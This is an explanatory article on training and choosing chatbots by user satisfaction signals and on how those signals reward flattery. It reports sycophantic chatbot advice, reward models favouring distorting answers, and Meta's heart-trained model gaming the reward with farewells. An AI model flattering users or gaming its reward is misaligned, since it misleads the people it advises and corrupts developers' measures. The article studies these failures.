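# Training and choosing AI models on user satisfaction signals, and how the signals are corrupted

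## What satisfaction signals are and how they become targets

A satisfaction signal is anything in a chatbot's usage logs, such as a thumbs-up or a grateful reply, that its developer takes as evidence that a user was pleased. Developers use these signals to monitor a service, train new models and help decide which version to release. The practice drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model days after releasing it because the update flattered people.

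Ideally, developers would know a conversation's benefit, meaning whether it left the user better off by standards the user would accept on reflection. Logs don't record this benefit, so developers use a proxy, a quantity they can measure in its place.

### Kinds of signal

Explicit signals are ratings that users choose to give, such as a thumbs up or down, a choice between two answers shown side by side, or an emoji reaction like the hearts Meta has trained a model on. Many users never rate answers, so developers also use implicit signals, which are drawn from what users do anyway.

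The richest of these signals is the user's next message. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, studied 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, a research chatbot from Meta. They tried judging each reply by whether the user answered at all, whether the answer had at least five words, or at least twenty, and whether its tone was positive, or joyful. They called all of these measures coarse and noted that a long answer might be a tirade.

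In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort complaints into four types: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for something the answer left out. In the conversations they labeled by hand, complaints were frequent in later turns and praise was rare.

Return visits are a slower signal. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats coming back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful. It also says that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, so a long session could indicate either success or failure.

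The last kind of signal is an estimate from a satisfaction classifier, a model that estimates from a conversation whether the user was satisfied or would have rated it well. The classifier can be very simple. The prompt printed in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) just instructs a language model to answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "neutral". *WildFeedback* (2024) used a more elaborate method, with GPT-4 deriving written criteria from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The listed signs of satisfaction include gratitude, praise, humor and the sharing of personal details. When applied to 148,715 conversations, the criteria identified dissatisfaction in 13,582, satisfaction in 5,447, and neither in at least 87 percent.

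Displeased users outnumber pleased ones by more than two to one in that count. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found the opposite in ChatGPT's own logs. They ran a classifier over users' next messages and found good interactions about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025. The services and definitions differ (*WildFeedback* counts "revise it" as dissatisfaction), so either ratio means little by itself. The trend is also hard to interpret because expressive use was growing, and conversations in which people expressed themselves had more than seven good interactions for every bad one, against 2.7 for technical help. The average could have risen somewhat without any answer getting better.

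Satisfaction signals can conflict, as in this invented case. A woman who wants to open a café pastes her business plan into a chatbot and asks for comments. The chatbot points out that her budget omits the rent deposit and runs out in the fifth month. She presses thumbs-down and types that she only wanted help with the wording. The chatbot then improves the wording and calls the plan impressive. She adds a heart and writes "amazing, thank you!!" Two months later she returns and has a long conversation with the chatbot because she cannot pay the deposit.

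The log now holds a thumbs-down and a complaint about the answer that could have saved her money, and a heart and warm thanks for the one that let the mistake stand. A classifier run on the end of that first conversation would very likely return "satisfied", and her return visit also counts as a success. None of these records is exactly false, since she did want help with the wording and was pleased to get it.

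### How a chat model is trained after pretraining

During pretraining, a language model gains its general abilities by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Developers train it to do that in a later stage called post-training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT.

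People or existing models write good answers to a broad set of prompts, and the developer first trains the model to imitate these answers. Imitation is limited by the examples, so the developer next needs a way to score answers that nobody has written in advance.

A reward model supplies the scores. In the standard method, human raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a separate model to give each answer a score *r* that fits those choices. A common form sets the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, this probability is 50 percent. It rises to about 73 percent if A scores one point higher and about 88 percent if A scores two points higher. A satisfaction classifier can also supply the scores, using its estimated probability of a thumbs-up.

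Either kind of model learns features that correlate with approval in its training data, whether or not those features cause the approval. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and gives each a weight. The weights matter as much as the signals, since adding a new signal reduces the influence of the existing ones.

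Most recipes also include a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A reward model is trustworthy only on answers resembling those it learned from, and a model under training can wander far from them. So the procedure maximizes, on average over the model's own responses,

reward − β × log(p_new / p_start)

where p_new is the probability that the model now gives to a response, p_start is the probability that it gave before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become ten times as likely costs about 2.3β (using natural logarithms), so it has to earn at least that much extra reward to be worth the change. Averaged in this way, the log ratio is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A small β lets the model go a long way in pursuit of the score. The penalty limits only the distance, though. It contains no information about which changes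 are good for users, and a short move toward flattery costs no more than an equally short move toward accuracy.

### What an A/B test is

Before fully launching a new model, a developer can try it on real users. In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns some users the old version and others the new one, then compares what the two groups do. If users chose their own version, enthusiasts might all pick the new one, and their enthusiasm could raise its share of thumbs-up. With random assignment and large enough groups, a clear difference is very probably due to the model.

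That is strong evidence about the quantities the test records, which OpenAI says include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test cannot detect effects on anything else. If the café owner had been in such a test, her heart reaction would have counted in favor of the flattering version within seconds, but a short test would have ended well before the unpaid deposit came to light.

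### One number, three uses

Suppose 80 percent of the ratings a chatbot receives are thumbs-up. The developer may use that number only as a measure. If it falls to 70 percent after some change, something has probably gone wrong, and the developer investigates. Reading the number doesn't change the model, so if the ratings were a fair indicator last month, they most likely still are.

Each step of reinforcement learning on a satisfaction score makes the model more likely to produce whatever raised the score, including behavior the developer never considered. Better answers raise the score, but in many conversations agreeing with the user does too.

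Choosing between versions is an intermediate case. The developer builds a few candidates, compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and releases the one rated best. No model has been trained on the ratings, but the choice still favors the candidate that earns the most approval, for good reasons or bad. A single choice between two candidates exerts little optimization pressure, or push toward a high score, but the pressure accumulates over repeated choices. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many smaller adjustments that it had tested separately.

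Pang and colleagues showed that selecting among a chatbot's replies can change its behavior without further training. They trained classifiers to predict signals based on the user's next message, had the chatbot write 20 candidate replies at each point, and kept the one with the highest predicted score. When the signal was whether the user would answer at all, the share of controversial replies rose from 17 percent to 24.5 percent, and the share of unfriendly ones rose from 9 percent to 12.5 percent. Human judges liked the selected replies no better than the original chatbot's. The researchers guessed that provoking people is a good way to get an answer. Selecting for a joyful answer of at least five words halved the share of controversial replies to 8.5 percent, and judges preferred these replies to the original chatbot's. Both signals had seemed like reasonable signs of a good conversation,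 and the difference between them became clear only when they were used to select replies.

The uses can also overlap. OpenAI used thumbs data in all three ways for the update it withdrew: as a reward in training, in the A/B test before launch and in monitoring afterwards. An A/B test that counts thumbs is a poor check on a model trained to earn them, because if the model has learned to win approval without helping, the test will score that as an improvement.

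### From classifier to benefit

Anyone who uses a satisfaction classifier to improve a chatbot relies on a chain of four things:

classifier's estimate → signal → felt satisfaction → benefit

The estimate is supposed to predict the signal, such as a thumbs-up or a word of thanks. The signal is supposed to show that the user felt satisfied, and that satisfaction is supposed to mean the user was helped. Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Moderate weaknesses also compound. If the correlation at each link were 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the estimate would correlate with benefit to the user at only about 0.51.

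Models that estimate satisfaction signals make ordinary errors. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, whole conversations and asked it to find the user turns that contained feedback. It found 36 percent of them, and 61 percent of the turns it flagged were correct. Human annotators agreed with one another fairly well on the same task, so the feedback was identifiable. Stronger models should do better, but in reinforcement learning they can't use the user's next message, because no user has read the newly generated response. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) reports that a classifier for an earlier generation of chatbots detected satisfaction with about 75 percent balanced accuracy (where guessing gets 50) from the conversation and the chatbot's reply, and about 95 percent when it also had the user's next message. A classifier that performs well on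 logs may therefore have a harder task when it is used as a reward.

Another reason the link between signal and feeling is weak is that people do not always write what they feel. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, took 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them, and tested whether software could detect the dissatisfaction from the user's next message. Their score was roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying answer, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Chance would give 17.8 percent, and the best methods reached about 33. One small model scored 32 from the chatbot's answer alone. The sample is small and better software might detect more, but much of the dissatisfaction seems to have left little trace in the text. Users can also express satisfaction they do not feel. Liu and colleagues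 found users praising a chatbot to coax it into harmful tasks, and such praise is poor evidence of whether they were satisfied.

Feeling satisfied is also different from being better off, and that difference is what hurt the café owner. In real logs, Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests. Those users may well have been sincerely pleased. OpenAI drew the same distinction after withdrawing its update, when it said it would measure usefulness over the long term and "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

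A developer can check whether a classifier still predicts user ratings by comparing its estimates with fresh ratings. A classifier that passes this check has predictive validity. Collecting more ratings can't show whether they still reflect how much users benefit, which is a question of construct validity.

Goodhart's law gives a general reason to expect trouble once a measure becomes a target. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone puts pressure on it to control the outcome. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the law to a paper on British monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart wrote for its Sydney conference in July 1975.

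Nearly half a century later, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, worked out a simple case in which people face a published scoring formula and can alter the facts about themselves that go into it, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. Each person shifts each input by its weight in the formula divided by how costly it is to fake, so the inputs with the most weight become the least reliable, other things being equal. Something similar can happen when a chat model is trained, even if the model doesn't deliberately game the score as a loan applicant might, because the training procedure finds the changes that raise the score most easily. If a classifier gives heavy weight to warm thanks, training will favor whatever draws warm thanks, such as praise for a business plan, which is easier to produce than a fix for its budget.

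## Choosing a signal: what ratings, sentiment and behavior record

Most chatbot users leave no feedback. Before optimizing for a satisfaction signal, a developer can use logs and a few small experiments to learn much about which users produce it, why they produce it, and what they don't yet know at that point.

### Who rates, and on what occasion

Pang and colleagues note that people who use a chatbot for their own purposes may not want to rate it, and that the ratings they do give may be unreliable. Users also rarely give feedback in the conversations themselves, especially praise. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models, and used a language model to classify the feedback in each user's next message. About 82 percent of the messages gave no explicit feedback and 17 percent were negative, which leaves roughly 1 percent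 for praise. Of the messages without explicit feedback, 86 percent were new requests unrelated to the last answer. Some of those users had presumably got what they needed, so counting praise misses much of a chatbot's success.

By contrast, about four in five button ratings on Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic, are thumbs-up. The services differ, and users also have different reasons for typing feedback than for pressing a button. A typed complaint may get the user a better answer, whereas typed praise brings no benefit and takes longer than pressing a button.

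People who press the button are unlikely to be typical. Anthropic says that users are more likely to flag very helpful or very bad conversations, so its ratings probably contain too many of both. Pressing either thumb also sends the company the full text of the conversation, without the user's name, which may deter people who have been discussing something private. Bad advice would often do the most harm in those conversations.

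Self-selection can mislead even a well-run experiment. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 8,000 of its 10,000 users, and 1 percent of the satisfied users press thumbs-up while 3 percent of the dissatisfied ones press thumbs-down. That gives 80 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, so 57 percent of the ratings are positive although 80 percent of users were satisfied. Now suppose a second version satisfies just as many people but has a warmer manner, and 2 percent of its satisfied users rate it. Its ratings will be 73 percent positive, and an A/B test would show a gain of 16 points with no change in satisfaction. Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but the people who leave ratings can still differ between the groups, because the version a person gets can affect whether that person rates it.

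Feedback also depends on why people use a chatbot. Liu and colleagues compared conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs, with those from Chatbot Arena, which people visit to evaluate models by asking a question and ranking the answers from two anonymous models. The Arena conversations are shorter and include more edge cases and badly specified tasks, while the WildChat ones are closer to everyday needs. Someone who has to hand in the result may not be satisfied by an answer that pleases a person testing a chatbot for five minutes.

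A developer can also choose when to ask for ratings. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine that showed a pop-up questionnaire under its AI-written summaries. The questionnaire collected five-point scores for 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users and asked for reasons. A pop-up reaches some people who would never look for a feedback button, though anyone can close it.

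### Ratings given before the outcome is known

Even representative raters can only rate what they know. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude users rate conversations that could lead them astray. They looked for three kinds of risk. In reality distortion, a conversation may leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming a suspicion that the neighbors are spying. In value judgment distortion, the user may hand over a moral judgment to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person. In action distortion, the user may hand over an action that ought to express their own values, for instance by sending a breakup message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

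One Claude model screened out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as routine coding, and a stronger one graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. Over 95 percent of the grades were within one level of a human's. With only four levels, that is a fairly lenient test, so the grades are better for comparing large groups of conversations than for judging single ones.

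Among 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, about one in 1,300 showed severe potential for reality distortion, one in 2,100 for value judgment distortion, and one in 6,000 for action distortion. Moderate or severe potential for any of these appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

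The researchers analyzed 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these, 79.8 percent were rated thumbs-up, though the monthly figure ranged from 72.8 to 83.7 percent and the mix of people rating may also have changed. They compared this baseline with the rates in two groups of conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion and those with signs in the text that the distortion had actually happened.

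| Kind of distortion | Thumbs-up rate where it could happen | Thumbs-up rate where it apparently had |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | above 79.8% | above 79.8% |
| Value judgments | above 79.8% | well below 79.8% |
| Actions | above 79.8% | well below 79.8% |

The pattern for potential distortion held across subject areas, so people being more generous when they talk about relationships doesn't fully explain it. The right-hand column suggests why the timing of a rating matters. Some users thought a message Claude had drafted was perfect, but after they sent it and saw it go badly, they came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Users who had taken up a conspiracy theory mostly hadn't discovered that anything was wrong, and they continued to approve.

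That contrast is weaker evidence than it appears because the researchers, to some extent, sorted conversations by the user's mood, which also affects ratings. The signs that a value judgment or action had gone wrong often included expressions of regret, and people who express regret can be expected to press thumbs-down. The signs of an adopted false belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which almost by definition come from pleased users. The middle column is more useful because it depends less on such remarks.

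The ratings being compared come from different conversations, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. A rating also covers the whole conversation, so a thumbs-up after forty messages may be for something other than the doubtful advice. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to an adviser, in which case their approval would not be a mistake. They can still say that the ratings were higher, when they should have been lower if users had noticed these risks and disliked them.

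The logs probably also undercount regret. In the December sample, 0.048 percent of conversations showed signs that someone had taken up a false belief, and 0.018 percent showed signs of an action the user's own values would not have supported. Many people who regret a message will never reopen the chat that produced it, so developers receive approval right away but learn of regret late or not at all.

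The overall thumbs-up rate would be a poor way to detect distortion. If 5 percent of rated conversations had potential for distortion, and users liked them 5 percentage points more often than the rest, those conversations would raise the overall rate by a quarter of a percentage point. The monthly figures on Claude.ai moved by more than that for other reasons.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would prefer the same kinds of answers as users. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations, each ending in a request that invited distortion, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a bad answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. A standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the best answer from samples of increasing size. Larger samples apply more optimization pressure. For comparison, they used one artificial scorer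 that always picked a distorting answer and another that always avoided one.

The standard reward model barely changed the share of distorting answers. It neither showed the clear preference for them that the thumbs data would suggest nor offered much protection against them. One of its choices shows how hard it is to judge which answers are disempowering. A tired user who had not eaten and had a report due at five o'clock asked the chatbot to "just decide" what to do next. An answer that told the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes, scored 0.84. Another gave nearly the same advice but added that the user knew the situation better and asked what seemed doable. It scored −0.14, though the researchers classed it as the less disempowering of the two. Many people would rank the two answers as the reward model did. The researchers found their own grader noisy, and it sometimes rated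 answers with identical advice differently depending on whether they included a phrase like "you know best".

### Flattering advice, tested by experiment

The Claude data can't show whether distorting answers cause higher ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested a closely related question in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) by randomly assigning people to receive flattering or critical advice.

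The researchers first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta endorsed the poster's conduct in 51 percent of these cases on average.

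Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States followed. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

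After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, 25 percent higher than the other group. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants' conviction that they were in the right rose by 43 and 62 percent and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21 and 28 percent. In messages that participants wrote to the other person, three quarters of those who had read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read flattering ones.

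But all the measures a developer might collect favored the flattering replies. Participants rated these replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and in both the live conversation and one of the imagined disputes were 13 percent more likely to say they would return for similar advice. The last result matters because companies often judge quicker signals by comparing them with return visits. A developer that checks a signal against retention, as Meta did before training on one, may find that the two agree because flattery raises both.

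Users also had trouble recognizing the chatbot's sycophancy, and often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one experiment, researchers told some people that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI thought less of the reply, but it changed their judgment just as much. A low rating therefore doesn't show that the advice had no effect.

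The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and included no neutral reply, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Without one, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from liking flattery and how much from disliking criticism. It is also debatable which group was better off. In the forum disputes, a crowd had at least heard the case and judged the author to be in the wrong. In the live conversations, the researchers knew only the participant's side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Still, a satisfaction signal ought not to depend this much on whether an adviser agrees with the user.

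### Does the measure fall when the product gets worse?

Cheng and colleagues in effect made the advice worse on purpose, and its quality rating rose. A developer can test any proposed signal in a similar way, by making the product worse in a way nobody disputes and checking whether the signal falls, as a good one should.

Kohavi (2012) describes the best-known example, in which a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent. According to Linden (2012), revenue per user rose by more than 30 percent because people clicked on the advertisements when the search results were useless. Bing tracked its progress by its share of searches and by revenue, so the bug looked like a large improvement on both of its main measures.

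Queries per user equal the number of things a person wants to look up multiplied by the number of queries each one takes. A better search engine should raise the first number, because people bring it more of their questions, and usually lower the second. The bug raised the number of queries each lookup took. The number of messages a person sends to a chatbot is ambiguous in the same way.

Linden recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon because they raised revenue in the very short term. The ads stayed on the site for months, until the company could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness and its own revenue.

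A developer could test candidate signals by deliberately giving a small random group of users a weaker model, or one that ignores part of each request, and seeing how each signal changes. A signal that rises rewards the fault, and one that stays flat fails to detect it. The tests should include some faults that users like, because a signal that falls when a chatbot forgets instructions can easily rise when it stops criticizing users' plans. Since the test gives real users a worse product, it should be small and short and avoid areas like medical advice.

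The choice of signal matters more as the systems that optimize it improve. Harry Shum, then head of research and development at Bing, wrote in his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's post *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that no measure of user satisfaction is perfect. Once machine-learning systems are powerful enough, he added, the substitute a company picks strongly affects the results people see.

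### Replies, joy and time on a page

The fuller results of Pang and colleagues' early experiment with BlenderBot show that a signal can do well on one check and badly on another. The first column of figures is the percentage of comparisons the new replies won minus the percentage the original chatbot's replies won.

| Signal used to pick replies | Lead with human judges | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
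|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| User answers at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Answer of at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| Answer not negative, at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13% | 6% | 60% |
| Joyful answer, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

The judges most liked the replies chosen to draw long answers from users, but those replies were also unfriendly more often than the original chatbot's. If the researchers had measured only preference, this signal would have looked like the best one. Every signal also made the chatbot ask for information more often, and one nearly doubled the rate. A chatbot can easily get a user to respond by asking a question, even an unnecessary one.

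Joy came out well in this comparison, but Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot with fewer controversial replies may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a bad day. Someone describing a bereavement is unlikely to respond joyfully to even the best reply. Joy is therefore a better signal for casual chat, which BlenderBot was built for, than for an assistant that people consult about their health or money.

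Behavior is no easier to interpret. In ordinary web search, engineers have long treated a visit of more than 30 seconds to a page as a sign that the user found it useful. Wang, Shi and colleagues explain why this fails when an AI-written summary appears above the results. The log shows the same long visit whether the summary left something out and the user had to look elsewhere, or the summary was good enough to make the user curious about a related subject.

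Behavior can still add information that the words lack. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) used about 2,100 conversations in which participants rated their own satisfaction, and tried to predict which conversation in a pair had the higher rating. A language model given the full text was right 70 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent). A second model, given only features such as delays, repetition and how far the conversation had moved from the user's goal, was right 68 percent of the time. Combining the two raised accuracy to 80 percent.

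Longer conversations tended to have lower ratings in that data, so treating length as engagement can be misleading. The meaning of a pattern also depended on the task. Wandering off topic was associated with dissatisfaction during troubleshooting but was not very informative during brainstorming. A developer who applies one behavioral rule to all conversations will therefore reward the wrong thing in some of them.

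### How noisy feedback is, and why that is only half the problem

Part of the difficulty is that users differ in their tastes and scoring habits. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, studied 6,474 chatbot replies that 90 users had scored from 1 to 5 while planning things like trips, recipes and gifts. They asked language models to guess the scores. When the models had only general instructions for judging quality, their guesses correlated with the users' scores at only 0.13 to 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A crude method that reused the same user's past scores did better, at 0.33. A language model with a summary of the user's tastes and scoring habits reached 0.36, which accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in scores.

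A score of 3 reflects both the reply and the person who gave it. Some users want a short recommendation, others want every step, and some hardly ever give a 5. If these differences are unrelated to what the developer is comparing, they average out over many ratings. When the true thumbs-up rate is 80 percent, the typical random error is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 independent ratings and about 0.13 with 100,000.

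Collecting more ratings does not average out an error that most raters share. *WildReward* gives an example from real logs, in which a model correctly refuses a sensitive request and the user complains. A reward model trained on such complaints learns to score compliance higher, and more complaints strengthen that bias. Cheng and colleagues measured another shared error, a preference for flattering advice. People who call user feedback noisy often mean both random and shared errors, but more data helps only with the random ones.

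How noisy user feedback appears also depends on how the results are evaluated. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that feedback taken from chat logs is a noisy basis for training. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) disputes this. In controlled tests and with feedback from real conversations, answers revised using a user's feedback fixed the problem the user had raised significantly more often than answers revised without it. Common evaluation methods obscured this gain because they favored general improvements in style over real corrections.

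That is a good objection to judging feedback by whether another model prefers the result, since a judge that doesn't know what the user wanted can easily favor a polished answer. But the objection doesn't settle whether the model should have acted on the user's complaint. The second answer to the café owner, for example, completely resolved her complaint but left the mistake in her budget.

### The case for listening to users anyway

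Developers who don't rely on user signals usually pay people to compare answers. Paid annotators can follow detailed instructions and take time to check facts, but they are not the users. An annotator who sees a request for a birthday message doesn't know the friend, the jokes they share or how formal the sender likes to be. Pang and colleagues argue that people who talk to a chatbot for their own reasons are the closest match to those who will use the next version, and that learning from their conversations requires no extra annotation because the conversations already exist.

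Wang, Guo and colleagues' results also support this argument. If language models with general instructions can barely predict a person's satisfaction, human strangers may well have trouble too, although the study did not test them. When an individual rating looks like noise to someone measuring average quality, it is often because the rating reflects what that particular user wanted.

Complaints are the most useful part of the feedback. A user who writes that the answer ignored the second half of the question has named a fault that the developer can check against the request. Pressing thumbs-down takes effort and brings no reward, so people seldom have a reason to do it unless they think something is wrong with the answer. Some complaints don't identify a fault, such as those about proper refusals or unwelcome criticism, but a developer can look for these by reading a sample. Praise is harder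 to check, because a comment like "amazing, thank you!!" contains no claim about the answer.

Annotators are also susceptible to flattery. Participants in two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments only imagined someone else's dispute, much as an annotator might, and they also rated the flattering replies higher. Anthropic's reward model did somewhat better on distorting answers than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did, which suggests that careful training data can remove some of the bias, but the model did not learn to avoid those answers.

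Annotators and users both rate advice before anyone has acted on it. Only users will find out how the advice turned out, and a developer can ask them later.

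## Training a model on the signal: two production systems

Companies rarely publish what happened when they trained a live product on its users' reactions. Meta published such results in 2025 for its Meta AI chatbot, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did so in 2026 for its coding agent. Both companies improved the signals they targeted in live tests, but they also found that training had taught their models unwanted ways to score well.

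### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) admit that choosing such a signal often begins with "vibes". They chose the heart because they wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret as positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction.

To check the last requirement, they compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down with retention, defined as whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first trying the chatbot. Their regression controlled for how many prompts the user sent on the first day and how many images they requested. A rate of hearts ten percentage points higher on that day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of staying. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5 percent higher odds, and in the thumbs-down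 rate with 7 percent lower odds.

These associations are weak. If 30 percent of new users normally stay, 8 percent higher odds would raise that to 31.6 percent. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference for this signal, since users put hearts on only about 0.1 percent of messages.

The regression also compares different people. Someone who likes chatbots may give more hearts and come back more often, whatever the replies are like. So the result doesn't show that a model trained to earn hearts would keep more users. Han and colleagues report the effect on hearts in their live test and name retention as a signal to explore in future work.

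### Turning hearts into a reward

Users give hearts to about one in a thousand ordinary messages. Han and colleagues wanted 100,000 replies with hearts for training, which at that rate requires roughly 100 million messages. They combined these replies with 900,000 without hearts. Each example consisted of up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest request, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They trained a version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart.

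A label of 0 means only that nobody added a heart. Many of those replies must have satisfied people who never use the feature, so the classifier learned to predict when people give hearts, which only partly depends on whether the reply is good. When tested on 5,000 later conversations, it would rank a reply that received a heart above one that didn't about 85 percent of the time. But it gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down, and filtering the training data barely helped. It was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

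Paid annotators usually compare two answers to the same request, but each heart comes from a different conversation, which makes it harder to work out what the user liked. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained a reward model on one answer from each pair in a public set of annotators' comparisons. It was only 3 percent less accurate than one trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. That is reassuring about the missing pairs, but an annotator had judged every answer in the public data, while a heart also depends on whether the user was in the mood to give one.

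Meta then trained a larger Llama 3 model on three tasks at once. It used reward models based on annotators' judgments for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the new classifier for hearts. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three otherwise identical runs, or 0, 9 or 23 percent of the total weight.

For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and the training procedure moved it toward the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This selection can quickly amplify a small preference. Suppose one reply in a hundred contains a goodbye, and the classifier always ranks such replies first. Almost 4 percent of sets of four replies will include a goodbye, so one round of selection nearly quadruples the share of goodbyes in the examples the model learns from.

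Each of the three tasks had its own prompts and its own reward model. On the prompts for hearts, only the heart classifier ranked the replies, so a charming reply was not penalized for being less useful.

### What the live test measured

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The first row below comes from this live test, and the helpfulness and safety figures come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts.

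| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the smaller weight and 28 percent with the larger one. The larger gain was 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. In every version, more than 99.8 percent of messages received no heart. For each user who gave a heart, many others may have been equally pleased and pressed nothing, but the test gives no way to count them.

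Meta calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 37 extra hearts per 100,000 messages for the larger weight, and about 1 to 19 for the smaller. This calculation treats every message as independent. But Meta assigned whole users to each version, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The 28 percent gain would very likely still be statistically significant under a stricter analysis, but the 9.7 percent gain might not be.

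Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 and 16 percent. Percentages of a reward model's score are hard to interpret because the zero point is arbitrary. Score differences are more informative because a formula converts them into preferences. A gap of 0.07 points means that raters would prefer the original version's answer about 52 percent of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56 percent. The larger weight thus reduced helpfulness moderately, but it did so for requests for help in general, whereas the extra hearts were concentrated in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

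### Where the goodbyes came from

When the researchers read the replies, they mainly noticed a more cheerful tone and more exclamation marks. The length of the replies hardly changed. The model also tended to end conversations. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" was almost four times the original rate, and both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?" When one user returned to an earlier conversation with a greeting, the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. Another user typed gibberish several times and received a new farewell each time.

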